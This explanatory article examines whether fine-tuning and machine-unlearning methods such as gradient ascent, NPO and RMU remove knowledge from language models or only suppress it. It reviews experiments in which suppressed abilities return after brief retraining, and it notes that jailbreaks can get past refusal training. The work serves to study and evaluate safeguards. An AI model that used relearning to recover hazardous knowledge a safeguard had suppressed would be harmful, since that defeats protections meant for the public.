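# Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper over pretrained capabilities, and what it predicts about unlearning

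## Pretraining, fine-tuning and unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, specific knowledge. Most unlearning methods for large language models are a kind of fine-tuning, a short round of further training after a much longer first one. What unlearning can achieve therefore depends on how fine-tuning changes a network. One account, which grew out of controlled experiments on small models, is that fine-tuning often leaves a model's abilities in place and adds a small, reversible change, or "wrapper", on top of them. If this also holds for unlearning, most methods hide knowledge instead of removing it, and a little further training should bring it back.

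### Weights, activations and training

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are neural networks made of a stack of similar layers. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which every layer then updates. In each layer, an attention step first brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and then a small feed-forward network processes the result. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

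Weights are the numbers in the matrices that do this computing. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. Activations are the vectors the network computes for a particular input, so they change from one input to the next. The distinction matters for unlearning because a model can store a fact in its weights even when its activations on some prompt show no sign of it.

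Pretraining is the first and by far the longest training run, on a very large body of text. For each position the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the token that actually follows, and computes a loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the true continuation $y$ of the text $x$. The loss is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The procedure then works out which small change to the weights would lower the loss fastest, and makes it:

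$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the weights move at each step. Over many steps, the model acquires most of its knowledge and skills.

Fine-tuning continues training on other data. The term covers many protocols, but Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, use it to mean further training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset, at a learning rate often 10 to 1,000 times lower than the average rate in pretraining. In their experiments on artificial languages, they pretrain a model of about three million weights at a rate of $10^{-3}$ and fine-tune it at $10^{-4}$, $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-6}$. Developers use the same method on far larger models to make them follow instructions or to stop them from producing toxic or dangerous text.

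Jain and colleagues observe that a pretrained model can usually respond to a prompt in several ways, some wanted and some not, and that careful prompting can draw out each of them. If fine-tuning stops an unwanted behaviour, it might have deleted the capability behind it, so that no part of the network computes it any longer. It might instead have left the capability running and learned a minimal transformation of its result, such as a negation, which they call a "wrapper". Or the network might now bypass the old capability and rely more on another that also fits the prompt.

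Someone who sees only the model's outputs cannot tell these possibilities apart, but they differ in how hard the capability is to recover. If the capability is gone, the model has to learn it again from the beginning. If a small transformation covers it, or a rival capability has taken its place, undoing a small change may be enough to restore it.

### What unlearning is for

The same question becomes pressing when fine-tuning is meant to remove something from a model. In the usual set-up, a developer has trained a model on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and picks out a forget set $\mathcal{D}_F$, whose content the model should lose. The rest is the retain set $\mathcal{D}_R$, on which the model's behavior should not change. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the ideal result as a model that behaves as if the forget set had never been in its training data.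 Retraining from scratch on the retain set alone would produce exactly that model, but this is usually too expensive for a large language model, so people look for cheaper methods.

One reason for unlearning is privacy. Models memorise parts of their training text, which can include personal details such as social security numbers. Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to have their data deleted. Copyright is another reason, since a model may reproduce passages from novels in its training data.

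*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) addresses models that could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The standard safeguard is to train the model to refuse such requests, but users can get round refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to slip past the training. Li and colleagues argue that a model that has unlearned the dangerous material is safer, because even a successful jailbreak could not extract it. This argument depends on unlearning removing the knowledge, and it mostly fails if the knowledge is still in the model but harder to access.

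The dangerous-knowledge case also needs a different kind of forget set. Someone who invokes a right to deletion can point to particular documents, but nobody has a complete list of the texts that taught a model about pathogens. Li and colleagues therefore aim to unlearn a whole domain from a limited sample. Their forget set is made up of research papers for biosecurity and documents collected from GitHub for cybersecurity. They use general encyclopedia text as the retain set. They also assembled retain sets closer to the two subjects, but the method did better with unrelated text, which was less likely to reteach the model the unwanted material.

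### The methods and their losses

Most methods express the two aims, forgetting and keeping, as one loss with two terms. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, write it as a weighted sum, which in slightly shorter symbols is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = F(\theta; \mathcal{D}_F) + \lambda\, R(\theta; \mathcal{D}_R).$$

Here $F$ is the forget term, $R$ is the retain term, and the positive number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the retain term. The retain term is often the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set. Another common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model's predictions and the original model's, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The methods differ mainly in the forget term.

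Gradient ascent is the simplest. It runs training backwards on the forget set, so that each step makes the true continuation less likely. This amounts to minimising the prediction loss with its sign flipped:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

Gradient ascent is based on the idea that if gradient descent put the knowledge in, ascent should approximately take it out. But the loss it minimises has no lower bound, because $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ goes to minus infinity as $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ falls towards zero, and the gradient from an example does not fade once the model has stopped predicting it.

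Gradient difference adds the counterweight. It performs ascent on the forget set and ordinary descent on the retain set at the same time:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_R}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the objective reduces to gradient ascent. The retain term helps preserve the model's other capabilities, but the forget term is still unbounded below.

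Negative preference optimization, or NPO, changes the forget term itself. Zhang and colleagues derived it from a method for training models on human preferences, in which each prompt comes with a preferred answer and a rejected one. They treat the forget-set text as the rejected answer and drop the preferred one, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

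Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss pushes the probability of the forget-set text down relative to where it started, and it cannot fall below zero. Its gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied, example by example, by

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

At the start the two models agree, so $W = 1$ and NPO has the same gradient as gradient ascent. As the model unlearns an example, $W$ shrinks and the example contributes less to the update. With $\beta = 1$, $W$ is about 0.18 once the probability of a passage has dropped to a tenth of its original value, and about 0.02 at a hundredth. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a simple logistic model whose forget examples have little in common with one another, the distance of the weights from their starting point grows linearly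 with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $W$ no longer shrinks and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

Random labels take another route and give the model something else to predict. The method swaps the true continuation $y$ for a different one, $\tilde{y}$, and trains in the ordinary direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x)\right].$$

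If the replacements are random, the model drifts towards spreading its predictions evenly, as a model that had never seen the text might. In other versions $\tilde{y}$ is a plausible false detail, an incorrect answer to a multiple-choice question, or "I don't know". Whether "I don't know" is good enough depends on what people expect from unlearning. Zhang and colleagues accept that it may be enough for a developer who only wants to stop the model from outputting certain content. But it is a poor imitation of a model that never saw the data, which would more likely give a fluent wrong answer.

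All of these losses act on the model's output probabilities. Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, acts on the activations in the middle of the network. Later papers credit it to Li and colleagues, and *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still ranks it among the most widely used unlearning methods. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give its loss as

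$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_F}\left\| h^{(l)}_{\theta}(x) - c\,u \right\|_2^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_R}\left\| h^{(l)}_{\theta}(x) - h^{(l)}_{\text{frozen}}(x) \right\|_2^2.$$

In this formula, $h^{(l)}(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer $l$ averaged over the tokens of the text, $u$ is a random unit vector, and $c$ is a constant that sets the length of the target vector $c\,u$. The forget term moves the activations for forget-set text towards the single point $c\,u$. The retain term keeps the activations for other text close to their values in a frozen copy of the original model.

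This should make the model forget because, if the training succeeds, the layers above $l$ receive nearly the same vector for every passage about the unwanted subject. The model's output then depends little on which of these passages it was given, so its answers are wrong or nonsensical.

One version of the WMDP paper describes a closely related method called Contrastive Unlearn Tuning. Li and colleagues take the activations for a prompt that describes a novice in some dangerous subject, subtract those for a prompt that describes an expert, and push the forget-set activations along the difference rather than in a random direction. They found it was enough to update three layers, the one where they compute the loss and the two just below it, so the rest of the network keeps its pretrained weights.

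It is less clear what RMU does to the knowledge itself. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forgetting*, describe the scaled random vector as noise that floods the network's internal signal and obscures the model's access to the target knowledge. If so, the knowledge may still be in the model.

### Suppression and removal

People use "unlearning" to mean either suppression, which makes knowledge hard to reach but leaves it in the weights, or removal, which takes it out of them. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) offers a criterion for telling them apart.

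Take a question that nobody could settle by guessing, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or in 1949. The answer is 1948. Now imagine that it had been 1949, and that the training text had recorded it that way. Pretraining would have produced somewhat different weights. An unlearning method removes the fact only if this difference disappears, so that the weights after unlearning would be no different, apart from the ordinary randomness of training, had the other date been the true one. Formally, if $Y$ is the correct answer, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U$ the unlearning procedure, then

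$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0.$$

The symbol $I$ stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only when the two are independent.

The condition about guessing exists because a model can often work out an answer from general knowledge. A model that knows roughly what the World Health Organization is can rule out a founding date a million years ago, and no one should expect a sensible unlearning method to change that.

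This test is strict, and some methods that seem successful judging by the model's answers fail it. If a method reliably makes the model answer 1949, the model gets the question wrong, but anyone who knows how the method works can reverse the answer and recover the true date, so the information is still in the weights. Gradient ascent fails for the same reason if it pushes the probability of the true date noticeably below that of its neighbour. A method passes only if the model ends up giving the dates equal probability, or if its preference between them doesn't depend on which one is true.

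Nobody can apply the criterion directly to a large model, because that would mean pretraining it many times with different facts, so researchers use indirect methods. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the activations at one layer to test whether they carry a given piece of information. If the probe does well on fresh examples, the network still computes that information at that layer, whatever it outputs. Pruning means setting selected weights or neurons to zero. Jain and colleagues select the ones whose removal should, by a first-order estimate, lower the loss on the old task the most. If the old ability returns after a few neurons are removed, those neurons were probably masking it. Relearning means briefly training an unlearned model on a small amount of data to measure whether the knowledge comes back. Jain and colleagues apply the same idea to fine-tuned models in general.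 They call it reverse fine-tuning, and they train on data from the original task at a learning rate even lower than the one used for fine-tuning.

Deeb and Roger point out weaknesses in both probes and relearning. A probe reads activations, so it can miss information that is stored in the weights but doesn't affect the activations on the inputs the researcher tries. Relearning can recover such information, but its results are hard to interpret without a baseline, because any model will learn a fact if trained on it for long enough. One baseline is a control model that never had the knowledge. Deeb and Roger instead retrain on some of the unlearned facts and test on others that can't be inferred from them.

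## What "capability" and "wrapper" mean

Probing, pruning and relearning are all used to test whether a model still has an ability, so how we interpret their results depends on what it means to have one. Jain and colleagues define this in two steps, first for a capability on its own and then for its relation to a new task. They call the definitions idealised and don't expect a real pretrained model's abilities to fit them perfectly.

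### Capabilities

Every input $x = (x_i, x_d)$ consists of an identifier $x_i$, which specifies the task, and the data $x_d$ to perform it on. In "count the letter a: a c a b", the identifier is "count the letter a" and the data is "a c a b". The set of possible data parts is $X_D$, and $M$ is a model with $L$ layers whose outputs lie in a set $Y$.

A capability $\mathcal{C}$ comes with a function $f_{\mathcal{C}}: X_D \to Y_{\mathcal{C}}$, where $Y_{\mathcal{C}}$ is a subset of $Y$. The function has to be surjective, which means that every element of $Y_{\mathcal{C}}$ is the right answer for at least one piece of data. It also comes with a sub-domain $X_{\mathcal{C}}$, the inputs whose identifier calls for this capability. The model possesses $\mathcal{C}$ if

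$$\text{for all } x \in X_{\mathcal{C}} \text{ there is a layer } l \le L \text{ such that } \mathrm{Read}_l(M(x)) = f_{\mathcal{C}}(x_d).$$

$\mathrm{Read}_l$ is a linear probe that the researcher trains on pretraining data to predict the answer from the model's activations at layer $l$. By this definition, a model can count a's if such a probe at some layer gives the right count for every string that comes with the instruction to count a's.

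The layer can be anywhere in the network, so a model can have a capability that is present partway through but never shows in its output. The definition also covers any answer the model reliably gives, because the model itself uses a matrix to turn its last layer's vector into scores.

The sub-domain is there because abilities have limits. An 8-bit adder adds correctly only when the result fits into 8 bits. Beyond that, it overflows and returns a well-formed wrong answer. Similarly, a language model may recognise the sentiment of a passage in one language and fail in another. Saying that a model "can add" or "can recognise sentiment" is incomplete without specifying the inputs.

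### Relevance, wrappers and revival

The other definition covers when a pretrained capability is relevant to a new task. Let $\mathcal{P}^{\text{FT}}$ be the full range of inputs for the new task, and $\mathcal{P}^{\text{FT,E}}$ the part of that range from which the fine-tuning dataset $\mathcal{D}_{\text{FT}}$ comes. Suppose that fine-tuning on $\mathcal{D}_{\text{FT}}$, which must be far smaller than the pretraining dataset, can turn $f_{\mathcal{C}}$ into a composite $g \circ f_{\mathcal{C}}$, which applies $g$ to the output of $f_{\mathcal{C}}$. If the composite is correct on all of $\mathcal{P}^{\text{FT,E}}$, the capability is relevant to the new task. It is strongly relevant if the composite is also correct on all of $\mathcal{P}^{\text{FT}}$, and weakly relevant if it isn't.

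When the task is to continue a film review in the same spirit, recognising the review's sentiment is strongly relevant. Spotting negative words is only weakly relevant, because they often accompany a negative opinion but not always. A review that opens by calling the film "definitely not bad" may go on to praise its twists, or to complain that the studio is wasting money. A model that had learned to continue reviews by looking for negative words could do well on a fine-tuning set where those words happened to match negative sentiment, and then fail on other reviews.

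Jain and colleagues call $g$ a wrapper when a weakly relevant capability is available and they can point to particular neurons or layers, usually in the latter half of the network, that seem to implement $g$. They call $g \circ \mathcal{C}$ a wrapped capability. If they remove those components, or train the model to forget the wrapper, and the model does well on its old task again, they say the capability has been revived.

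*TuCo* (2025), a paper on measuring how much fine-tuning contributes to a given response, describes wrappers as usually concentrated in a small part of the network and easy to remove with further fine-tuning. Both properties are experimental findings, and the definition of relevance doesn't specify where $g$ is located or how hard it is to undo.

### A worked example: counting letters

Suppose that pretraining has taught a model to count the letter a, so that $f(x_d) = n_a$, the number of a's in the string. A developer now fine-tunes it to count b's, but every string in the fine-tuning set happens to contain exactly one more b than a. One of them is

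> a c a b b a b b

One fine-tuning string has three a's and four b's. The model could learn to count b's, or it could keep counting a's and add one, which is the composite $g \circ f$ with $g(n) = n + 1$. Adding one gives the right answer here, $3 + 1 = 4$, and on every other fine-tuning string, so the training loss doesn't favor counting b's. Adding one to a number the model already has is also a much smaller change than building a second counter.

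Now try it on

> a a a b

The model counts three a's, adds one and answers 4. The truth is 1.

A cleverer wrapper would not help. Both strings contain three a's, so $f$ gives 3 for both, and $g(3)$ can only be one number, while the right answers are 4 and 1. In general, if $h$ is the new task, some $g$ with $h = g \circ f$ exists only if

$$f(x) = f(x') \;\Rightarrow\; h(x) = h(x')$$

for all inputs $x$ and $x'$ of the task. Among the fine-tuning strings this holds, because two strings with equally many a's also have equally many b's. Among strings in general it fails. Counting a's is therefore weakly relevant to counting b's, and no amount of training on such strings could make it strongly relevant.

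In the experiments of Jain and colleagues, a model that had rarely counted b's in pretraining had, after fine-tuning, close to 100% accuracy on strings with the regularity and close to 0% on strings without it. If the same model had often counted b's in pretraining, it would already have a strongly relevant capability, with $g$ the identity function, and fine-tuning would only have to make the model use it more. Relevance is therefore always relative to a task, and one model can have both strongly and weakly relevant capabilities for the same task.

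### What a wrapper is not

People use several other terms for what fine-tuning does to a model, and they are easy to confuse with "wrapper".

Catastrophic forgetting happens when the weight changes for learning a new skill overwrite an old one. Jain and colleagues compiled a short program for counting a's into the weights of a small transformer, then fine-tuned the model to count b's. After fine-tuning at a learning rate of either 0.01 or 0.1, it no longer counted a's correctly. They report that they could revive the old capability after fine-tuning at 0.01, even with a learning rate of only 0.0001, but not after fine-tuning at 0.1. By the definition, $f_{\mathcal{C}}$ is still readable at some layer if fine-tuning only added a wrapper, but at no layer after true forgetting.

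A model with a refusal habit recognises a certain kind of question and declines, without necessarily working out the answer, whereas a wrapper takes the answer as its input. The difference shows up when someone rephrases the question. In a small imitation of jailbreaking, Jain and colleagues pretrained a model with three tokens that all meant "count". They paired one token with all three letters and the other two only with a. They then fine-tuned the model to count b's using the token for all letters. Afterwards the model could no longer count a's with that token, but it still did so perfectly with either of the others, provided that counting b's had been common enough in pretraining.

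The line isn't sharp, though. Probes recovered the number of a's from the middle layers even when the prompt used the token that had stopped working. If a model computes a complete answer and then replaces it with "I can't help with that", its refusal also fits the form $g \circ f$, with a constant $g$.

A low-rank update is a limit on how the weights may change. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the developer freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so that the change has small rank. Rank alone doesn't tell anyone what happened to a capability. For a unit vector $u$, the rank-one change

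$$W' = W - u u^{\top} W$$

deletes everything that $W$ writes in the direction $u$. If a capability's result travelled only along that direction, a very small update in this sense has just destroyed it. In the other direction, Jain and colleagues found wrappers after ordinary fine-tuning, which puts no limit on the rank.

A newly learned skill leaves the old capability intact but doesn't use it. After Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the compiled model on strings without the regularity, at a learning rate of 0.01, it counted b's correctly on 98.8% of such strings. It now attended to the b's as well as the a's. The old computation had survived, but the new answers didn't depend on it. When every fine-tuning string had the regularity and the learning rate was the same, the model was right on only 0.2% of strings without it. Both models had learned the same task, judging by their fine-tuning loss,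 but only the second had a wrapper.

### Can anything count as a wrapper?

The definition of relevance does not directly limit $g$. If $g$ receives only a count, as in the example, some composites are impossible. But the later layers of a network receive whole activation vectors, which contain far more information than a count.

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in a standard transformer with random starting weights, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token, and that training by gradient descent doesn't change this. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two prompts that produced the same activations. They also give an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from a single layer's activations at every token. If the activations determine the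 prompt, then any function of the prompt is also some function of the activations. Every new task can then be written as some function $g$ applied to the pretrained network's activations, even if the pretrained network is useless for that task.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove something similar about a wider class of claims. To argue that a network implements an algorithm, researchers often find a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's internal variables, then swap activations between two inputs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. If the map may be arbitrarily complicated, under mild assumptions one exists between any network and any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues reached 100% on this check with untrained, randomly initialised language models, on the task of identifying which person in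 a sentence receives something.

So the claim that fine-tuning turned $f$ into $g \circ f$ is empty unless $g$ is limited in some way. It seems reasonable to require that $g$ be a simple function, sit in a small part of the network, and take little training to learn. Jain and colleagues include only the last requirement in their definition, and only indirectly, through the size of the fine-tuning dataset.

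Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a way to measure cheapness. Train the model on $n$ examples and record its loss $\ell$ on each one before it learns from it. When training is over, measure the average loss $L_{\text{test}}$ of the final model $\theta^*$ on fresh examples. The excess description length is the total gap:

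$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\, \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*) \,\right].$$

With base-2 logarithms, it measures how many bits of useful structure training has moved from the data into the weights. Random labels give a value near zero because they contain nothing that helps with new examples.

Suppose the counting model can already count a's and only has to learn which of sixteen possible numbers to add. It starts with equal probability on each number and learns perfectly from the examples. Its loss on the first example is $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits, and that example identifies the number. The loss on every later example is zero, so the final loss is zero and the total is 4 bits. A model that couldn't count would keep adding to its total loss until it learned to.

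This gives "cheap" a meaning, but it doesn't define a wrapper by itself. For example, learning to answer "7" to every question takes few bits, but it wraps nothing. A change that takes few bits can also produce complex behaviour. A model that can count and write in French may need very few bits to start giving its counts in French, although the French draws on a large body of pretrained skill. So calling a change a wrapper also requires evidence, such as from pruning, that the new behaviour uses the old capability. Nobody has set a limit on how many bits or neurons a wrapper can involve, so whether something is a wrapper is a matter of degree.

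### Does the probe do the work?

A linear readout involves training, and the thing being trained might learn the task itself instead of reading off what the model has computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They give the probe a control task made of randomly assigned labels, which it can only solve by memorising, and compare:

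$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, which is one reason to keep the readout linear. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, low selectivity means nobody can tell whether the probe has picked up spurious features.

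Control tasks are an imperfect check too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probe read a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one. If the probe alone were solving the control task, its accuracy shouldn't depend on which model it reads.

A probe can also recover letter counts easily, even from a network that doesn't count. If a network's attention merely averaged the vectors of the letters in a string of fixed length, the average would already encode the fraction of a's, and a linear layer could turn that into a count. The best safeguard is probably a comparison with a network that never learned to count. In the fine-tuned model, a probe could also get the number of a's on strings with the regularity by finding the number of b's and subtracting one. Jain and colleagues avoid this by testing their probes on strings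 without the regularity.

None of this shows that the model uses what the probe finds. Belinkov (2021) notes in the survey *Probing Classifiers* that a probe can predict a property that plays no part in the model's own task. This is a bigger problem for the wrapper account than for the weaker claim that the information is present, because a wrapper has to act on the pretrained capability's output. Probes can show that $f$ survives, but showing that $g$ is applied to its output requires interventions such as pruning.

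### Is linear too strict?

The decoder should be required to be linear, because an unrestricted decoder could reconstruct the prompt from the activations and then answer the question using information stored in the decoder itself. It could appear to find the founding year of the World Health Organization in a network whose training data never mentioned the organisation.

But if we keep the requirement, the definition will exclude capabilities whose results the model stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues point to growing evidence that networks encode some concepts this way, and a linear probe would miss them. So a successful linear readout, with the right controls, is good evidence that a capability is present, but a failed one is weak evidence that it is gone. This matters most for unlearning, where people hope the readout will fail.

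There is some evidence that linearity is more than a convenience. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) built composite tasks by taking a relation that a language model already knows, such as which continent a place is in, and giving each answer an arbitrary label. If Europe becomes "crab" and Asia becomes "zebra", the answer for Paris is "crab". Here $f$ maps places to continents, and $g$ is the relabelling.

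They fine-tuned eleven models on such labels for some of the subjects, without stating the rule, and tested them on the others. For example, a model trained to answer "crab" for Paris might be tested on whether it gives the same answer for Munich. Every model learned its fine-tuning subjects perfectly, but success on the unseen subjects varied. Across 70 relations, this success correlated with how well a linear probe could read the original answer from the pretrained model's activations for the subject. The correlation was 0.87 to 0.92 within each model, and still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model could recall the original facts, how many answers and fine-tuning subjects there were, and how often the subjects appeared in pretraining text.

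In the terms used here, a linearly readable relation tended to be strongly relevant to its relabelled version. When a relation was hard to read linearly, the models could still recall it but tended to generalise badly. Their mistakes fit this pattern too. When a wrong label was translated back into the original answer it stood for, that answer was more often among the probe's top guesses than among the pretrained model's own. This is a correlation, and the experiment doesn't test whether the old relation survives fine-tuning, but it does suggest that fine-tuning builds on the kind of information described in the definition.

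### Is a fact a capability?

The relabelling experiment treats a body of facts as a function, which seems to be the only way to make facts fit the definition of a capability. A single fact fits it badly because, if the sub-domain contains only one question, such as when a certain person was born, a linear layer can learn to give the right date while ignoring the activations. Every network, including an untrained one, would then have the capability.

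One fix is to treat the whole relation from people to their dates of birth as the function, and to test the probe on people who were not in its training data. Mehri and Schütze do this for the relations they study. But the fix works best when many subjects share an answer, as many cities share a continent. They only use relations in which each answer has at least five subjects, and they score only the first token of each answer, so their result has little bearing on facts as specific as a person's full date of birth.

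One could instead say the capability is looking up dates of birth in general, and each date is an entry in the table it uses. That is closer to how people talk about knowledge, but then a model could lose one entry and keep the capability, and the definition has no term for the lost entry. Whether the wrapper account carries over to unlearning depends partly on whether a forget set is more like a skill or a few entries in such a table.

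## Fine-tuning meant to delete a capability

Jain and colleagues tested the counting example on small models that they had pretrained to count letters. In most of these experiments, the model lost its ability to count a's as a side effect of learning to count b's. Unlearning aims to cause the loss, and training a model directly against an ability might remove it for good. Jain and colleagues ran two experiments relevant to this possibility, one with the counting models and one with models that write children's stories.

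### Training a counter to answer wrongly

They call the counting version randFT. Their usual fine-tuning prompts ask for the number of b's. The randFT prompts ask for the number of a's, which the model can already count, but the training target is still the number of b's. Given "count the letter a" and the string a a a b, the model learns to answer 1 instead of 3. This trains the model away from the correct answer on the inputs that call for the old ability.

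They then reverse fine-tuned these models and measured how quickly the correct count of a's returned. They compared the speed with three other runs:

- **From scratch.** An untrained model learns to count a's. This is the cost of learning the whole task from nothing.
- **From another letter.** A model that has learned to count b's from scratch learns to count a's. It already has most of what counting requires, so this run comes closest to a control model that lacks only the ability in question.
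- **After ordinary fine-tuning.** A model that lost its count of a's while learning to count b's learns it again. If training against the correct answer does deeper damage than losing it by accident, randFT models should be slower than this one.

They focused on the setting where revival takes longest, in which only one in a thousand counting prompts had asked for b's during pretraining. Even there, the randFT models recovered about as fast as the ordinarily fine-tuned models, and faster than those in the other two runs.

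The margin in this setting is not huge. In their main experiment, the model recovered the ability to count a's in about 3,000 steps after ordinary fine-tuning, while the model that had only counted b's needed about 4,500 and reached perfect accuracy only at the higher of the two learning rates they tried. When b's were more common in pretraining, revival took between 100 and 1,000 steps. For those settings they reused a control that had never learned to give wrong answers and so had nothing to unlearn. They point out that this favours the control, but the randFT models were still faster.

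Linear probes gave similar results. In most settings, they recovered the number of a's about as well from the randFT models' layers as from the pretrained model's. Probe accuracy dropped only with the higher learning rate and rare b's, which is also where it dropped after ordinary fine-tuning.

So training directly against the old answer did no more lasting damage than ordinary fine-tuning. But randFT is a weak attack on a capability, because its loss depends only on the final answer and doesn't discourage the network from counting a's along the way. If every fine-tuning string has one more b than a, the easiest way for the network to answer wrongly is to learn the wrapper from the earlier counting example, which fails Deeb and Roger's criterion for removal.

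When the strings lack this regularity, a model that can count b's can easily treat the instruction "a" as if it meant "b" instead. This changes how the model reads one token but not its ability to count a's. In both cases, one would expect that ability to return quickly, given the training signal. The most similar unlearning method is the version of random labels that uses a fixed, plausible wrong answer. The result is weaker evidence about gradient ascent or RMU, which give the model no alternative task to learn.

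### Children's stories without twists

Counting letters is very different from writing English, so the other experiment uses TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each story has labels, including up to three features such as "Dialogue", "Bad Ending" or "Twist". Jain and colleagues used a version that puts an instruction with these labels before each story, so a model trained on it learns to write stories that fit the labels. In one story labeled "Twist", a sudden wind blows a sleeping old engine off the tracks, and a bird fetches friends to push it back.

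They pretrained models of 91 million weights on these stories for 30,000 steps. At the end the models could write coherent stories of several paragraphs to a given instruction. They then fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists, with three protocols that imitate what a developer might do to stop a model from producing, say, toxic text:

- **Filtering** removes every story with a twist and fine-tunes on the rest.
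- **Filtering with randomised instructions** also adds "Twist" to the instructions of stories that have none, so the model learns to ignore the request.
- **Filtering with mixed instructions** also replaces "Foreshadowing" with "Twist" wherever it appears in an instruction, so the model learns that a request for a twist is a request for foreshadowing.

The protocols differ in how directly they address the unwanted behaviour. Plain filtering leaves no requests for a twist in the data, so the training has little influence on how the model responds to one. The mixed protocol resembles randFT, because it trains the model to respond to an old instruction with a different ability it already has.

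All three protocols raised the model's loss on stories with twists, and a larger learning rate raised it more. To test whether the ability was gone, Jain and colleagues reverse fine-tuned the models on stories that all had twists. As a control, they pretrained another model on data without twist stories, then trained it on the same twist stories.

They also trained a linear probe on each layer's activations, averaged over the last ten tokens of a story, to decide whether the story had a twist. The model that had seen twists in pretraining set the upper limit for the probe's accuracy, and the control set the lower one. At the smaller learning rate, no protocol removed a meaningful amount of information about twists. At the larger rate, the models lost somewhat more, but still little compared with the gap between the model that had seen twists and the control. The probes for other features,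 such as foreshadowing and bad endings, did about equally well on every model, including the control, so the small loss was specific to twists.

The probes are limited evidence for two reasons. Their accuracies all fall between roughly 85% and 95%, so a probe could usually detect a twist even from the activations of the model that had never seen a twist story in training. The probes also test whether a model's activations distinguish stories with twists from other stories as it reads them, not whether it can write one. Jain and colleagues argue, plausibly, that a model must recognise twists to model such stories, but it could still recognise them after losing some of its ability to model the stories.

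### How often the models wrote twists

As a more direct measure, Jain and colleagues asked each model for stories with a twist at several points during reverse fine-tuning and had a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 decide whether each story contained one. The medium learning rate in the table is a tenth of the average pretraining rate and the small one is a hundredth. Step 0 is the model immediately after the deletion protocol.

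| Fine-tuning to remove twists | Learning rate | Step 0 | Step 30 | Step 300 | Step 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | medium | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering, randomised instructions | medium | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering, mixed instructions | medium | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Filtering | small | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Filtering, randomised instructions | small | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
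| Filtering, mixed instructions | small | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
| Control, pretrained without twists | not given | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Jain and colleagues conclude that all the fine-tuned models relearn to write twists from less data than the control. The relevant differences are at steps 30 and 300, because by step 3,000, a tenth of the length of pretraining, the control writes twists as often as most of the others.

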